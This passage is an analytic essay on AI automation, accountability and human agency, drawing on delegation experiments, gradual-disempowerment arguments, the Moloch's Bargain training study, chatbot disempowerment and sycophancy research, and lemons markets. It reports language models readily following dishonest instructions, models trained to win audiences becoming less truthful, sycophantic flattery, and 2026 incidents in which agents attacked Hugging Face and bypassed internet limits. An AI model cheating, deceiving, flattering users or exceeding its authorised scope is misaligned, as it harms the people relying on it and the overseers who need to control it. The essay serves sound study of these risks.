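Receivers cannot fine software as they can a human delegate, so it is also relevant that in another version of the experiment the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split with a probability of 40%. First players lost 2.98 points when the die chose the unfair split, compared with 4.64 when they chose it themselves. Delegating to the die therefore reduced their punishment by about a third, whereas delegating to a person reduced it by more than two thirds. Human delegates chose the unfair split about as often as the die did, so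 most of this difference probably comes from having another person to blame.

This suggests that a deployer is better protected when it buys software from an outside provider than when it writes its own, because people can blame the provider instead. But the receivers in the experiment knew who had chosen what. People who face opaque automation often don't, so the experiment does not measure the effect of opacity. Hiding who made each decision could protect the deployer further, or it could lead people to blame the only organisation whose name they know.

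People also delegate to avoid blaming themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten private die rolls and paid them the reported number in cents for each roll. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Among those who had to delegate the reporting to a machine, the share fell to about 75% when they wrote explicit rules, such as which number to report after rolling a two. It was about 50% when they chose a set of examples to train the machine, and about 15% when they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

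People cheated more when their instructions to the machine were vaguer. Participants who used the dial did not have to tell the machine to lie. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they also cheated more when the instructions were vaguer. A manager who tells a software supplier to reduce the cost of claims is in a similar position to a participant with the dial, because she does not have to say which valid claims the software should refuse.

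Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for language models. About a quarter of the instructions in the die-roll task asked for some cheating, and people did not ask machines to cheat detectably more than they asked humans to. In a tax task, where the money went to the Red Cross, people wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

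The human and AI agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. These models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) date from 2023 and 2024, so current systems may behave differently. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating, most effectively when a message added to the user's own instructions forbade the specific act. Such a message helps little when the person giving the instructions also decides which prohibitions to add.

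After trying both kinds of delegation, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. But the participants were not running businesses. A firm that automates to save on wages may lose employees who would have refused a dishonest instruction, even if that isn't its aim.

Courts can respond to both kinds of delegation because they need not assign blame as the receivers in Zurich did. A court can hold a deployer responsible for a decision no matter who or what made it, and can also hold the provider responsible. For example, the US Department of Justice sued the software company RealPage in 2024, alleging that its pricing algorithm helped landlords fix rents. Köbis and colleagues add that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A company's records may contain the target it set and the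 training data it chose, while a conversation between a manager and a claims officer may leave no record.

Courts can use this evidence only if someone brings a case and can obtain the records. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Anderson and Rainie that he expected laws within a decade to set high standards for human oversight and accountability, and to shut down systems that fell short. Andrew Nachison of the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, an American fair-lending group, was more cautious. In a comment published by Pew Research Center, he said that new laws might give people greater insight into decisions on mortgages and insurance, but that transparency "is not the same as agency". A borrower may learn exactly why the software rejected her and still be unable to change the result.

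### When revenue no longer depends on people

Governments also rely on people who can refuse. Officials may decline to carry out an order, workers can strike, and taxpayers can withhold money or leave the country. These threats give rulers a reason to treat people tolerably even where elections are weak or absent. Drago argued in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could remove this reason, and Drago and Laine (2025) devoted a series of essays with the same title to the argument.

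The name refers to the "resource curse". *Rentier states* get most of their income from a natural resource such as oil instead of from taxes on their citizens. Despite this income, they do worse at raising ordinary people's living standards than comparable countries with more varied economies. Drago attributes this to incentives, and expects organisations that replace workers with AI to face similar ones. If their revenue comes from "intelligence on tap instead of people", they no longer earn a return on educating people or preparing them for work.

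In a hypothetical example, schooling costs a government $10,000 per person and raises what that person will produce by $50,000. The government taxes that at 30% and gets back $15,000, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue will pay for schooling. If AI then does so much of the same work that schooling adds only $25,000, the tax falls to $7,500, which is less than schooling costs, and the ruler stops paying for it.

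The incentive to provide recourse could weaken in the same way. If a benefits agency wrongly cuts off a worker whose taxes and labour the state needs, the state loses too. This loss is part of *L* in the formula for the value of review, and it shrinks as the state relies less on the people it makes decisions about. Exit also puts less pressure on firms when customers lose their wages, because those customers have less to spend and a firm loses less if they leave.

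All this depends on how far AI replaces human work. The Future of Life Institute's podcast page *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) describes the essays as exploring what happens if AI becomes "the dominant factor of production". The strong form of the argument is a forecast about a possible economy, so it cannot explain why a firm or agency hides its decisions today. A weaker form needs much less automation. If an employer can replace all its workers with software, those workers can no longer gain leverage by threatening to strike, even if the rest of the economy still depends on human labour.

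As long as a government holds fair elections and respects the results, it needs people's votes even if it no longer needs their taxes, and AI does not reduce the number of votes they have. A ruler who wants to ignore a defeat usually needs officials, police and soldiers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If software can do enough of their work, fewer people can stop the ruler. Elections are therefore a much weaker safeguard where they depend on the cooperation of staff whom the government could replace than where courts and other institutions already protect them.

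Who owns the capital also affects how much firms and governments depend on the public. If many people own shares in the companies that use AI, or receive income from a public fund that owns such shares, they remain customers and taxpayers even without wages. A government that taxes this income still depends on a broad public. If a few people own most of the capital, the government has to bargain mainly with them. But ownership gives people power only as long as somebody enforces their property rights. If a government confiscates shareholders' dividends, they need a court that will rule against it, whereas workers can withdraw their labour without a court order.

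The resource curse has well-known exceptions. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Princeton University reports on a model in which resource-rich regions settle into either a narrow economy with weak institutions or a diversified economy with strong ones. Regions that had more human and social capital before extraction began were much more likely to reach the better outcome. By analogy, countries with effective courts, educated citizens and competitive elections would have the best chance of staying accountable as they adopt AI. But in the model, a shock such as a fall in commodity prices can push even a diversified economy with strong institutions into dependence on its resource, and recovery is difficult even if conditions later improve.

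These comparisons cannot settle what AI would do. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* on the LessWrong forum objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show that good institutions alone prevented the curse. The reader also found the scenario implausible because it seems to assume that AI will become able to do every job and then stop improving before it becomes dangerous. The first objection applies to both sides, since Norway's success also doesn't prove that institutions would protect people from the effects of AI. Oil states also still need people to run their hospitals, courts and police, so no existing country shows what happens when a government can replace those workers too.

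## The case that competition itself removes people from decisions

Competition may lead a firm to take people out of its decisions even when its directors would prefer to keep them involved. Suppose every health insurer in a market pays doctors to check the refusals its software proposes, and then one insurer dismisses its doctors. That insurer can answer in seconds and charge less. If employers choose health plans by price and speed, the other insurers lose business until they dismiss their doctors too. This pressure does not depend on any insurer gaining from secrecy, and more scrupulous directors would still lose customers if they kept their doctors.

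This argument and the market argument share the premise that competition forces firms to supply what buyers reward. They differ on what that is, since buyers may care more about speed and price than about having a person in the process. The argument could hold even in an industry of small, honest firms.

### How rivals can make review unaffordable

Each insurer that stops reviewing raises the cost of review, *c* in the earlier formula, for the rest. In another example with invented numbers, reviewing a decision costs each of ten insurers $5, plus $1 in lost business for every rival that has stopped reviewing. The errors that review prevents would cost one insurer $4.50 per decision, the next $5.50, and so on up to $13.50.

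The first insurer stops reviewing decisions because it is paying $5 to save $4.50. Review now costs the others $6, so the second insurer stops too, which raises the cost to $7 for the rest. This continues until the last insurer stops because review would cost it $14 and save it $13.50. Nine of the ten would have kept their reviewers if everyone else had. A rule requiring all ten to keep them would cost the first insurer 50 cents per decision and leave the other nine better off than if everyone stopped.

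The chain can also break easily. If review saved the second insurer $7, it would keep reviewing after the first one stopped, and so would the remaining eight. If customers didn't mind waiting, only the first insurer would stop. The argument is therefore strongest in markets where buyers notice speed and price and where review saves firms little.

### Two earlier versions of the argument

Researchers worried about this pressure before today's AI products existed. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argued that machine learning favours goals that are easy to measure. For example, it is easier to train software to persuade a voter than to help her work out which candidate would create the society she wants. He expected institutions to pursue measurable substitutes for what people want, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes, until human reasoning could no longer compete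 with large-scale trial and error. Some states might slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano was describing what could happen if researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators intend.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) made competition the main cause. In his story, companies buy software that advises managers, and the managers soon let it direct their staff. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, until their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. Antitrust law offers little help because it is based on harm to consumers, and the goods are cheap. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive but machines do not.

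Critch retold the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of being bypassed. Both versions ended the same way as the original, because the pressure to produce more remained no matter who took each step. He concluded that correcting one AI system or one company would not be enough, and that society would also have to reduce this pressure. The scenarios are imagined, so they illustrate a mechanism but don't show how likely it is.

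### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the argument to economies, cultures and states. They use *alignment* to mean how far a system, whether an institution or an AI, satisfies what people want. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
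2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to influence laws.
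6. If several systems drift in this way together, people could lose the power to command resources or affect outcomes, and eventually even the means to survive.

The second and least familiar step is that people who lose their income to AI also lose influence over what firms produce. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. If software does that work better, she loses her income. Earlier machines did not have this effect on the whole economy, because they automated narrow tasks and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may leave people far fewer tasks to move to, and the third step depends on that forecast.

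They name four pressures that would push firms in this direction. Companies that keep strict human oversight would fall behind those that hand over control. Software can be copied cheaply, while a person needs years of training. Employers must pay payroll taxes and obey labour law when they hire a person, but few equivalent rules apply to using AI. Finally, firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. This could weaken human review even where managers still want it. For example, an insurer that stops training claims officers will later have few people able to check its software.

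This could happen without people becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues describe a *relative* disempowerment, in which economic growth, shares or government payments keep people comfortable while AI systems make more and more decisions. A household might have a higher income than today but less say over what the economy produces. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

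A government could try to repair the economy by taxing AI profits and paying the money to citizens. But citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes, the danger Drago described. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect some remedies to move the problem from one institution to another. They also argue that companies made rich by automation would use their money to resist such remedies, as tobacco companies once used theirs to influence laws and public attitudes.

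### Why aligning each AI system may not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this drift could occur even if every AI system followed its instructions. In the earlier example of the insurers that dismissed their doctors, each insurer's software might follow its policies exactly, report honestly and never seek power. The insurers would still have dismissed the doctors, because each wanted to keep its customers. Better-behaved software would make it easier to dismiss them, since the insurer would have less to fear from leaving the software unsupervised.

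A well-aligned AI adviser might warn an insurer that everyone would be better off keeping the doctors. But the insurer would lose out by following that advice unless its rivals did the same. A private agreement between them would be hard to enforce and might break competition law. The adviser would also be working for the insurer, so it could do its job perfectly and still leave the patient with no one to hear her case.

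This shows that alignment with each owner's instructions is not enough, though it could still help, since advisers that owners trust might help them negotiate enforceable rules. The size of the disadvantage also matters. Firms with slightly higher costs often survive, so if review added 1% to an insurer's costs, a modest customer preference for review could keep the insurer in business. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the gap will grow because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee closely. They infer this from incentives and cannot yet point to an economy where it has happened.

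Their proposed remedies include laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it. They also suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. A steady rise in that share among firms gaining customers would support their argument, especially if firms that kept people in charge were losing customers.

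### Training models to win an audience

Researchers can already test part of the fourth step, the claim that AI will pursue harmful rewards more effectively. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over a simulated audience. "Moloch" is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for competition in which everyone sacrifices something they value to keep up.

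The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source. Another language model played 20 audience members with different biographies, each of whom compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing models with two methods. One taught them to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught them to predict the audience's comments. A separate language model then checked the messages for misconduct.

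The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model's messages won 55% of contests against the untrained model's.

| Misconduct | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
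| Elections: disinformation | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | +3.0 | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections: populist language | Llama | +4.9 | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Llama | +2.4 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

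Misconduct rose in nine of the ten rows, and the imitation method produced the same pattern. But most of the rates were low. For example, Llama's misrepresentations rose from about 23 to about 27 in 1,024 sales pitches. Misconduct and success also did not always rise together. Qwen's pitches won barely more often after training, yet they misrepresented products about 40% more often. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation.

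The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than this. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure comes from Llama trained by imitation, and the second from Llama trained with text feedback. With imitation, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in misconduct. The "increase in sales" is a gain in win-rate points, and no actual sales took place.

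The tests for misconduct were crude. The disinformation test flagged any figure that was not in the source, even if it was true, and the populism test checked for charged phrases such as "take back". El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Sales misrepresentation and populism rose again on average, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The results for sales and populism are therefore more reliable than the others.

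El and Zou then asked people to compare Llama's sales texts from before and after text-feedback training. The 38 participants whose answers counted saw up to 49 products between them and preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This is close to the gain in the simulation. However, the reported significance test treats the choices as independent, even though each person made about 24 of them. Participants also never received a product, so they could not discover any false claims in its description. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims, which would weaken the effect.

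This experiment shows that rewarding a model for winning can make it less truthful even when its instructions demand honesty. It does not show competition removing people from decisions, because no firm in it dismissed a reviewer. A seller could train a model this way without intending to deceive anyone, and would need little computing power, since each training run took one or two hours on a single processor. A person who checked the messages might catch the false ones, but would also slow the seller down. Providers can limit some of this training. OpenAI blocked El and Zou from training one of its models on election content, although they found no comparable block for sales or social media.

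### What AI developers did in 2026

AI developers compete intensely and publish some of their safety commitments, so it is easier to see when they drop one. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the competition argument, we would expect this to happen to a promise that binds only one firm.

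Yet developers did pause later in the year. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

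After more incidents in September, OpenAI went further and said it would pause other training and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India article *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

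Stopping was therefore possible despite competition. But a company whose agents break into other organisations' computers risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so stopping may have been the more profitable choice. We can't tell from these events how much of the restraint came from conscience and how much from fear of these consequences. The events are consistent with a weaker version of the competition argument, in which a firm will not promise in advance to fall behind its competitors but will accept a delay once a danger is obvious and publicly linked to the firm.

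Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026): placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first on its own. A firm can admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but it risks falling behind them if it slows down alone.

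None of this shows what an ordinary insurer or employer will do. The developers were deciding when to train and release their products, whereas an insurer decides whether a person should check each refusal. A few wealthy companies can survive delays that might ruin a firm with thin margins. The attack on Hugging Face was also hard to ignore, while only the patient and her doctor may ever learn of a wrongly refused scan.

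### Resistance from the public and rivalry over reliability

People may also organise against automation before it goes as far as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that their scenario includes feedback that speeds up the loss of control but none that slows it. He thinks they treat the public as onlookers, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters in the United States went on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

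He also argues that fear of AI could change its course before the most advanced systems arrive. He calls this a *social singularity*, the point at which people's expectations about AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A warning about disempowerment could then prevent it. He concludes that a uniform, worldwide loss of control is unlikely because institutions differ, with stricter laws in the European Union, tight political control in China, and a lighter approach in the United States.

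Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect companies to use their wealth to oppose it and restrictive countries to fall behind. Whether they are right may depend on where firms compete. The four American states that ban AI as the sole decision-maker in insurance refusals apply the ban to every insurer they regulate, so none of these insurers can win customers there by removing people from refusals entirely. A domestic rule doesn't protect an exporter in this way if its foreign rivals can ignore the rule.

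Jedlička's historical cases also support both sides. He accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also allows that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it. His critique gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but it does not show that individual firms face less competitive pressure.

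Rivals compete on reliability as well as speed and price. Critch acknowledges that firms have sometimes competed to match or exceed each other's standards, and that competition works differently from one industry to another. A firm whose software makes expensive mistakes can lose customers to a slower firm that catches such mistakes. In the example of the ten insurers, the risk of losing customers would increase what review saves each firm and could stop the chain at the first insurer.

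Competition on reliability favours human review only while reviewers make decisions more reliable. Better software weakens the case for review, and if reviewers begin to add errors, a firm that wants to be known for accuracy has a reason to remove them. Patients would then receive fewer wrong refusals but might have nobody to question about those that remained. A patient who wants a person to hear her case, even when the software is right, would have to rely on a law requiring it or on enough customers being willing to pay for it.

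## Do people want control enough to choose products that give it?

Markets can protect human agency only if enough buyers value control and can recognise a product that offers it. People often say they value control, as most participants did after the delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues. But saying so requires no sacrifice, so a company can't tell from such answers how many customers would pay more, wait longer or do extra work to stay in control.

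What people say they want can also differ from what they choose when they use a product, and from what they endorse later. Suppose a woman says she would never let software speak for her. After an argument with her sister, she asks a chatbot to write an apology. It is late and the draft sounds better than hers, so she gives it a thumbs-up and sends it unchanged. A week later she may be glad she sent it or wish she had used her own words. The chatbot company can easily record her use of the product and her rating, but it learns about any regret only if she complains, uses the product less or leaves.

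### What people will pay to decide for themselves

Control has *instrumental* value when it leads to a better result, as when a driver overrides her navigation app because she knows a road is closed. It has *intrinsic* value if she would rather pick the route herself even when both routes take the same time. Intrinsic value could sustain demand for control even if the software were nearly perfect.

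In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed an experimental method to measure how much people value the right to decide, apart from any benefit it brings them. They found that the large majority of their subjects valued the right itself. The experiment predates today's AI products, but it supports one part of the market argument, that many people want control for its own sake.

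The size of this preference also matters. If having the final say is worth $2 a month to a customer, she will pay an extra 50 cents a month for an override button, but not an extra $5 for a human reviewer. Intrinsic demand is therefore more likely to preserve cheap controls than expensive human labour. It may also do little for people who are subject to someone else's decisions. A patient doesn't decide whether her insurer covers a scan, whether the insurer uses software or a doctor to make the decision, so wanting to decide for herself gives her no reason to prefer the doctor.

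*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which keeping a decision could cost people money. Participants made 30 decisions online, judging whether pictures of skin showed signs of cancer, whether a lender should approve loans, and whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents. For every decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems.

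One group of 30 people could see which systems were good. A good system was right 90% of the time, whereas earlier studies suggested that people would be right only about 55% of the time on their own. Someone who cared only about earnings would have delegated almost everything, but the group delegated 57.7% of its decisions. This cost participants 147 coins on average, nearly a fifth of what they could have expected from full delegation. A typical participant kept about 13 decisions and lost an average of about 12 coins on each, or 40% of the reward for a correct answer.

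Erlei and colleagues suggest a preference for control as one explanation, but participants may also have overestimated their own ability or distrusted the systems despite the information about them. The experiment did not separate these explanations. Across all the groups, people more familiar with a task delegated it less, which could reflect either confidence or a wish to use their skills. If overconfidence explains most of the result, the demand for control should shrink as customers learn how often the software outperforms them. Each decision was also worth only a few cents, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would give up to control a decision about their own loan or health.

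### What people hand over to a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary chatbot use outside an experiment. They analysed 1.5 million conversations held between 12 and 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. They looked for conversations that could push a user in one of these directions.

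| Potential for | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms false beliefs or supplies false information | The AI repeatedly confirms a user's belief that relatives and government agencies are conspiring against him |
| Distorted value judgments | The user hands moral judgments to the AI | The AI labels a user's partner "toxic" and tells the user to leave |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions or actions that express personal values | The AI writes a user's romantic messages word for word, and the user appears to send them unchanged |

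Sharma and colleagues distinguish potential from actual disempowerment by comparing the chatbot to a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their own health. That power creates a potential for disempowerment, but patients lose nothing if the doctor acts as they would want. Relying on somebody else's judgment is often sensible, and a transcript rarely reveals the user's deeper values.

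To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. One Claude model filtered out those that were irrelevant, and a more capable one rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential. In a validation test, more than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating passes even when the human chose "severe".

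Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

The risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software development made up roughly 40% of use, so a chatbot could earn a good reputation among programmers while giving harmful advice to people in a personal crisis. Buyers who rely on its general reputation would learn little about that risk.

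Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of all conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message the AI wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since a person who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

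Sharma and colleagues checked whether users disliked such conversations by examining a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall average. Users did not seem to object to the features that worried the researchers, at least when they gave their ratings.

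Ratings were lower when users recognised a problem. Conversations in which a user had actually acted against her values, or adopted a judgment that wasn't her own, scored well below average. The low scores partly reflect the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret. But conversations where users had adopted false beliefs still scored above average. Most of those users kept their new beliefs, so they saw no reason to complain or leave. Adding competitors would not help in such cases, because the harm itself hides the reason to leave.

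These ratings don't prove that users prefer to lose control. They apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may reflect a lasting human desire to defer. Users usually asked for the verdict or the script themselves, and some might still be glad they got it years later. If so, a company that tried to protect their agency by refusing to write the script would be giving them less of what they want.

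Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The share rose even within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics cannot fully explain the increase. New models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the people who give ratings may have changed.

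A company does not have to train its models to maximise these ratings. Developers often use a *preference model*, software that scores possible answers to imitate people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from a chatbot, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best answer from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering answers among its picks did not change much as the sets grew. The preference model did not reproduce the strong preference for such answers that the raw ratings seemed to show, but it didn't reliably steer the chatbot away from them either.

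Two of the study's four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation, and the company supplied both the conversations and the models that classified them. The other two, who list the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, an earlier paper arguing that AI could erode human influence. The team published its classification prompts, so other companies can repeat the analysis on their own chatbots. Until they do, the rates apply to one company's users in one week.

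### Flattery that sounds like honest advice

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter their users too much. They randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot, which is not possible with ratings from ordinary use. They began by testing 11 models, which endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but the models cleared them in 51% of cases.

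Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, over eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat some participants' actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other participants' actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Yet they trusted it more and rated its answers 9% higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher. In a companion experiment, 804 people read a fictional dispute and a single AI response to it, and the effects were in the same direction.

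The comparison makes flattery look more attractive than it might be in a real market. The other chatbot had instructions to disapprove of whatever the person had done, so participants may have disliked unfair criticism without preferring flattery to balanced advice. Each person used only one version, so nobody chose between the two, and people who say they would return to a chatbot may not do so. The researchers also deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some of the people who felt more justified afterward may have been right.

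Buyers may not recognise which product gives them what they want. Participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often for it as for the disapproving one. A customer looking for an honest outside opinion could therefore pick the flattering product because she mistakes it for the honest one, and the company would see her choice as demand for flattery.

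Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it encourages people to adopt and keep using a product. If every provider trains on users' immediate approval, they will all share a bias toward flattery, and competition does not cancel shared biases in the models of Collina and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that users might lose trust in a chatbot once they could see its flattery, as they would with an insincere friend. If so, a candid rival could win customers by exposing the flattery, provided customers believed the rival.

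### When buyers cannot tell good from bad

Buyers who know what they want can still fail to get it. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained why, using the example of bad used cars, which Americans call "lemons". Only the seller knows whether a car is a lemon, so buyers offer what an average car is worth, which is too little for the owner of a good one. Some owners of good cars withdraw, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less. In the worst case only lemons remain, even though buyers would have paid a fair price for a good car.

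The same could happen to human review. In another example with invented numbers, a careful insurer's health plan costs $100 to supply and is worth $120 to an employer, because doctors properly check every refusal. A careless insurer's plan costs $70 and is worth $75. If employers can't tell them apart and half the insurers are careful, a plan is worth $97.50 on average. No employer will pay $100, so the careful insurers must leave the market or stop checking. They can survive only if their share of the market, *s*, satisfies

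120*s* + 75(1 − *s*) ≥ 100,

which means that at least 56% of insurers must be careful.

Akerlof's buyers know that bad products exist and protect themselves by paying less, unlike the unaware buyers in Gabaix and Laibson's model of shrouding. But their suspicion doesn't solve the problem, and the lower prices can even drive honest firms out of the market.

Erlei and colleagues used the rest of their experiment to test how well people cope when the quality of AI systems is hidden. Another 300 participants faced the same 30 decisions and ten AI systems, but three, six or nine of the systems were lemons that gave the right answer only 15% of the time. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score from earlier tests. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons, as might happen if a product does well on a benchmark and fails in practice.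 Participants did not know how many systems were lemons, but they learned after each decision whether the answer was correct.

The middle columns of the table follow from these figures. The last combines the groups with and without scores.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | Chance if chosen from those with high scores | Decisions people delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
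| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 60% |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 48% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 33% |

On their own, participants would have been right about 55% of the time on average, so they should generally have delegated everything when there were three lemons and nothing when there were nine. They adjusted in the right direction, but far too little. Their estimates of the number of lemons barely improved over the 30 decisions, despite constant feedback. A patient whose insurer refuses a scan has much less to learn from, because she sees one decision and may never find out whether it was right.

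The accuracy scores helped participants choose better AI systems. With three lemons, people who saw the scores got about 1.2 more answers right out of every ten than people who saw only names. With six lemons they got about 0.8 more right, and with nine there was no clear gain. But the scores made no detectable difference to how often people delegated, and did not make them noticeably better at judging when to rely on AI at all. Better product information may therefore help customers find good software without leading them to keep more decisions for themselves.

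The experiment tested only the buyers' side of the market. Erlei and colleagues fixed the sellers' behaviour, so sellers could not withdraw good systems as they do in Akerlof's account. The researchers also replaced the pool of systems after each decision, so participants could not return to one that had served them well. Real customers can stay with a brand they trust, so reputation may protect them better than it could in the experiment.

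An imperfect label can still keep good sellers in business. Suppose every careful insurer in the earlier example can display a badge for human review, and a third of the careless ones manage to get it too. Among the insurers with a badge, the careful share is then

*s* ÷ [*s* + (1 − *s*)/3].

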